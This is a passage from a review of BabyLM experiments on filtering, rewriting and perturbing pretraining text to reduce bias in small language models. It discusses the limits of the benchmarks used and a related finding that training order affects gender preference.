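| Remove as many non-toxic sentences | the same slight loss | smaller reduction than from removing toxic ones |

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that toxic text increases bias. They suspect that rewriting it helped less than removing it because Llama introduced its own style and biases. Toxic sentences often mention women or minorities, so removing the sentences also removes many references to these groups, while rewriting can keep those references. This could also explain why rewriting helped less. *What Are They Filtering Out?* found that other filters also remove many such references. A control that removed harmless sentences about the same groups would help distinguish the two explanations.

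The rewriting result also affects how to interpret the perturbation experiment. Llama rewrote only about 3% of the sentences, yet performance rose slightly in the rewriting experiment too. Either cleaning a small share of the text is enough to improve performance, or differences of this size are common between single runs.

Removing toxic text may have disadvantages that these tests don't measure. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that adding toxic text to pretraining made a model more toxic at first, but less toxic once it had been steered away from toxic output. The BabyLM organisers have nevertheless adopted the cleaning procedure and released a detoxified corpus for the 2026 competition (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). Anyone who repeats the CDA experiment on the new default text will therefore start from a different baseline.

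### Easier tests for weaker models

The performance score averages three tests: BLiMP, which measures grammar; a BLiMP supplement, which includes questions and dialogue; and EWoK, which measures basic knowledge of the physical and social world. In EWoK, a model has to match contexts with the sentences that fit them, and random guessing scores 50%. The team left out GLUE because fine-tuning and testing took two to three hours per model.

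*GPT or BERT* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2024) lists scores for the organisers' low-compute baseline, which is the type of model used in these experiments, and for the fully trained LTG-BERT. The two sets of scores come from slightly different test sets.

| Test | Low-cost baseline | LTG-BERT |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 69.2 | 85.3 |
| BLiMP supplement | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| EWoK | 51.9 | 56.0 |
| GLUE | 68.4 | 77.9 |

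LTG-Baseline scores barely above chance on EWoK, a test of world knowledge that makes up a third of its performance score. That third would hardly change even if perturbed text damaged a model's knowledge of the world. The results are therefore better evidence about grammar than about knowledge. They also don't show whether perturbed pretraining affects GLUE scores at this size.

The bias score is the average of CrowS-Pairs and the fill-in-the-blank part of StereoSet, two tests with many faulty items. The average gives a broader picture than either test alone, but it doesn't show whether racial bias fell along with gender bias. Scores of 46 and 54 would also average to a perfect 50, hiding the bias in each. Trhlik and colleagues didn't measure extrinsic bias, which appears in a model's behaviour on a task, because they judged the models too weak for advanced tests of it. They tested only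 in English. They recommend using small models to find promising methods, then checking those methods on larger models.

They also say that masked models can't replace autoregressive ones in this research. An earlier experiment suggests one reason for caution. In *DECAF*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Rogers (2025) pretrained a 14-million-parameter Pythia model from scratch on the BabyLM corpus, using five seeds. They removed about 500,000 sentences with masculine pronouns to match the number with feminine pronouns, then presented one gender mostly in the first half of training and the other mostly in the second.

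On WinoBias sentences, the models favoured whichever pronoun they had seen most recently, and this preference lasted until the end of training. Reversing the order of the "he" and "she" sentences reversed the final preference, so training on equal numbers of each was not enough to make these models neutral. CDA and the perturber change who appears in the text, but the order of the training text can also matter.
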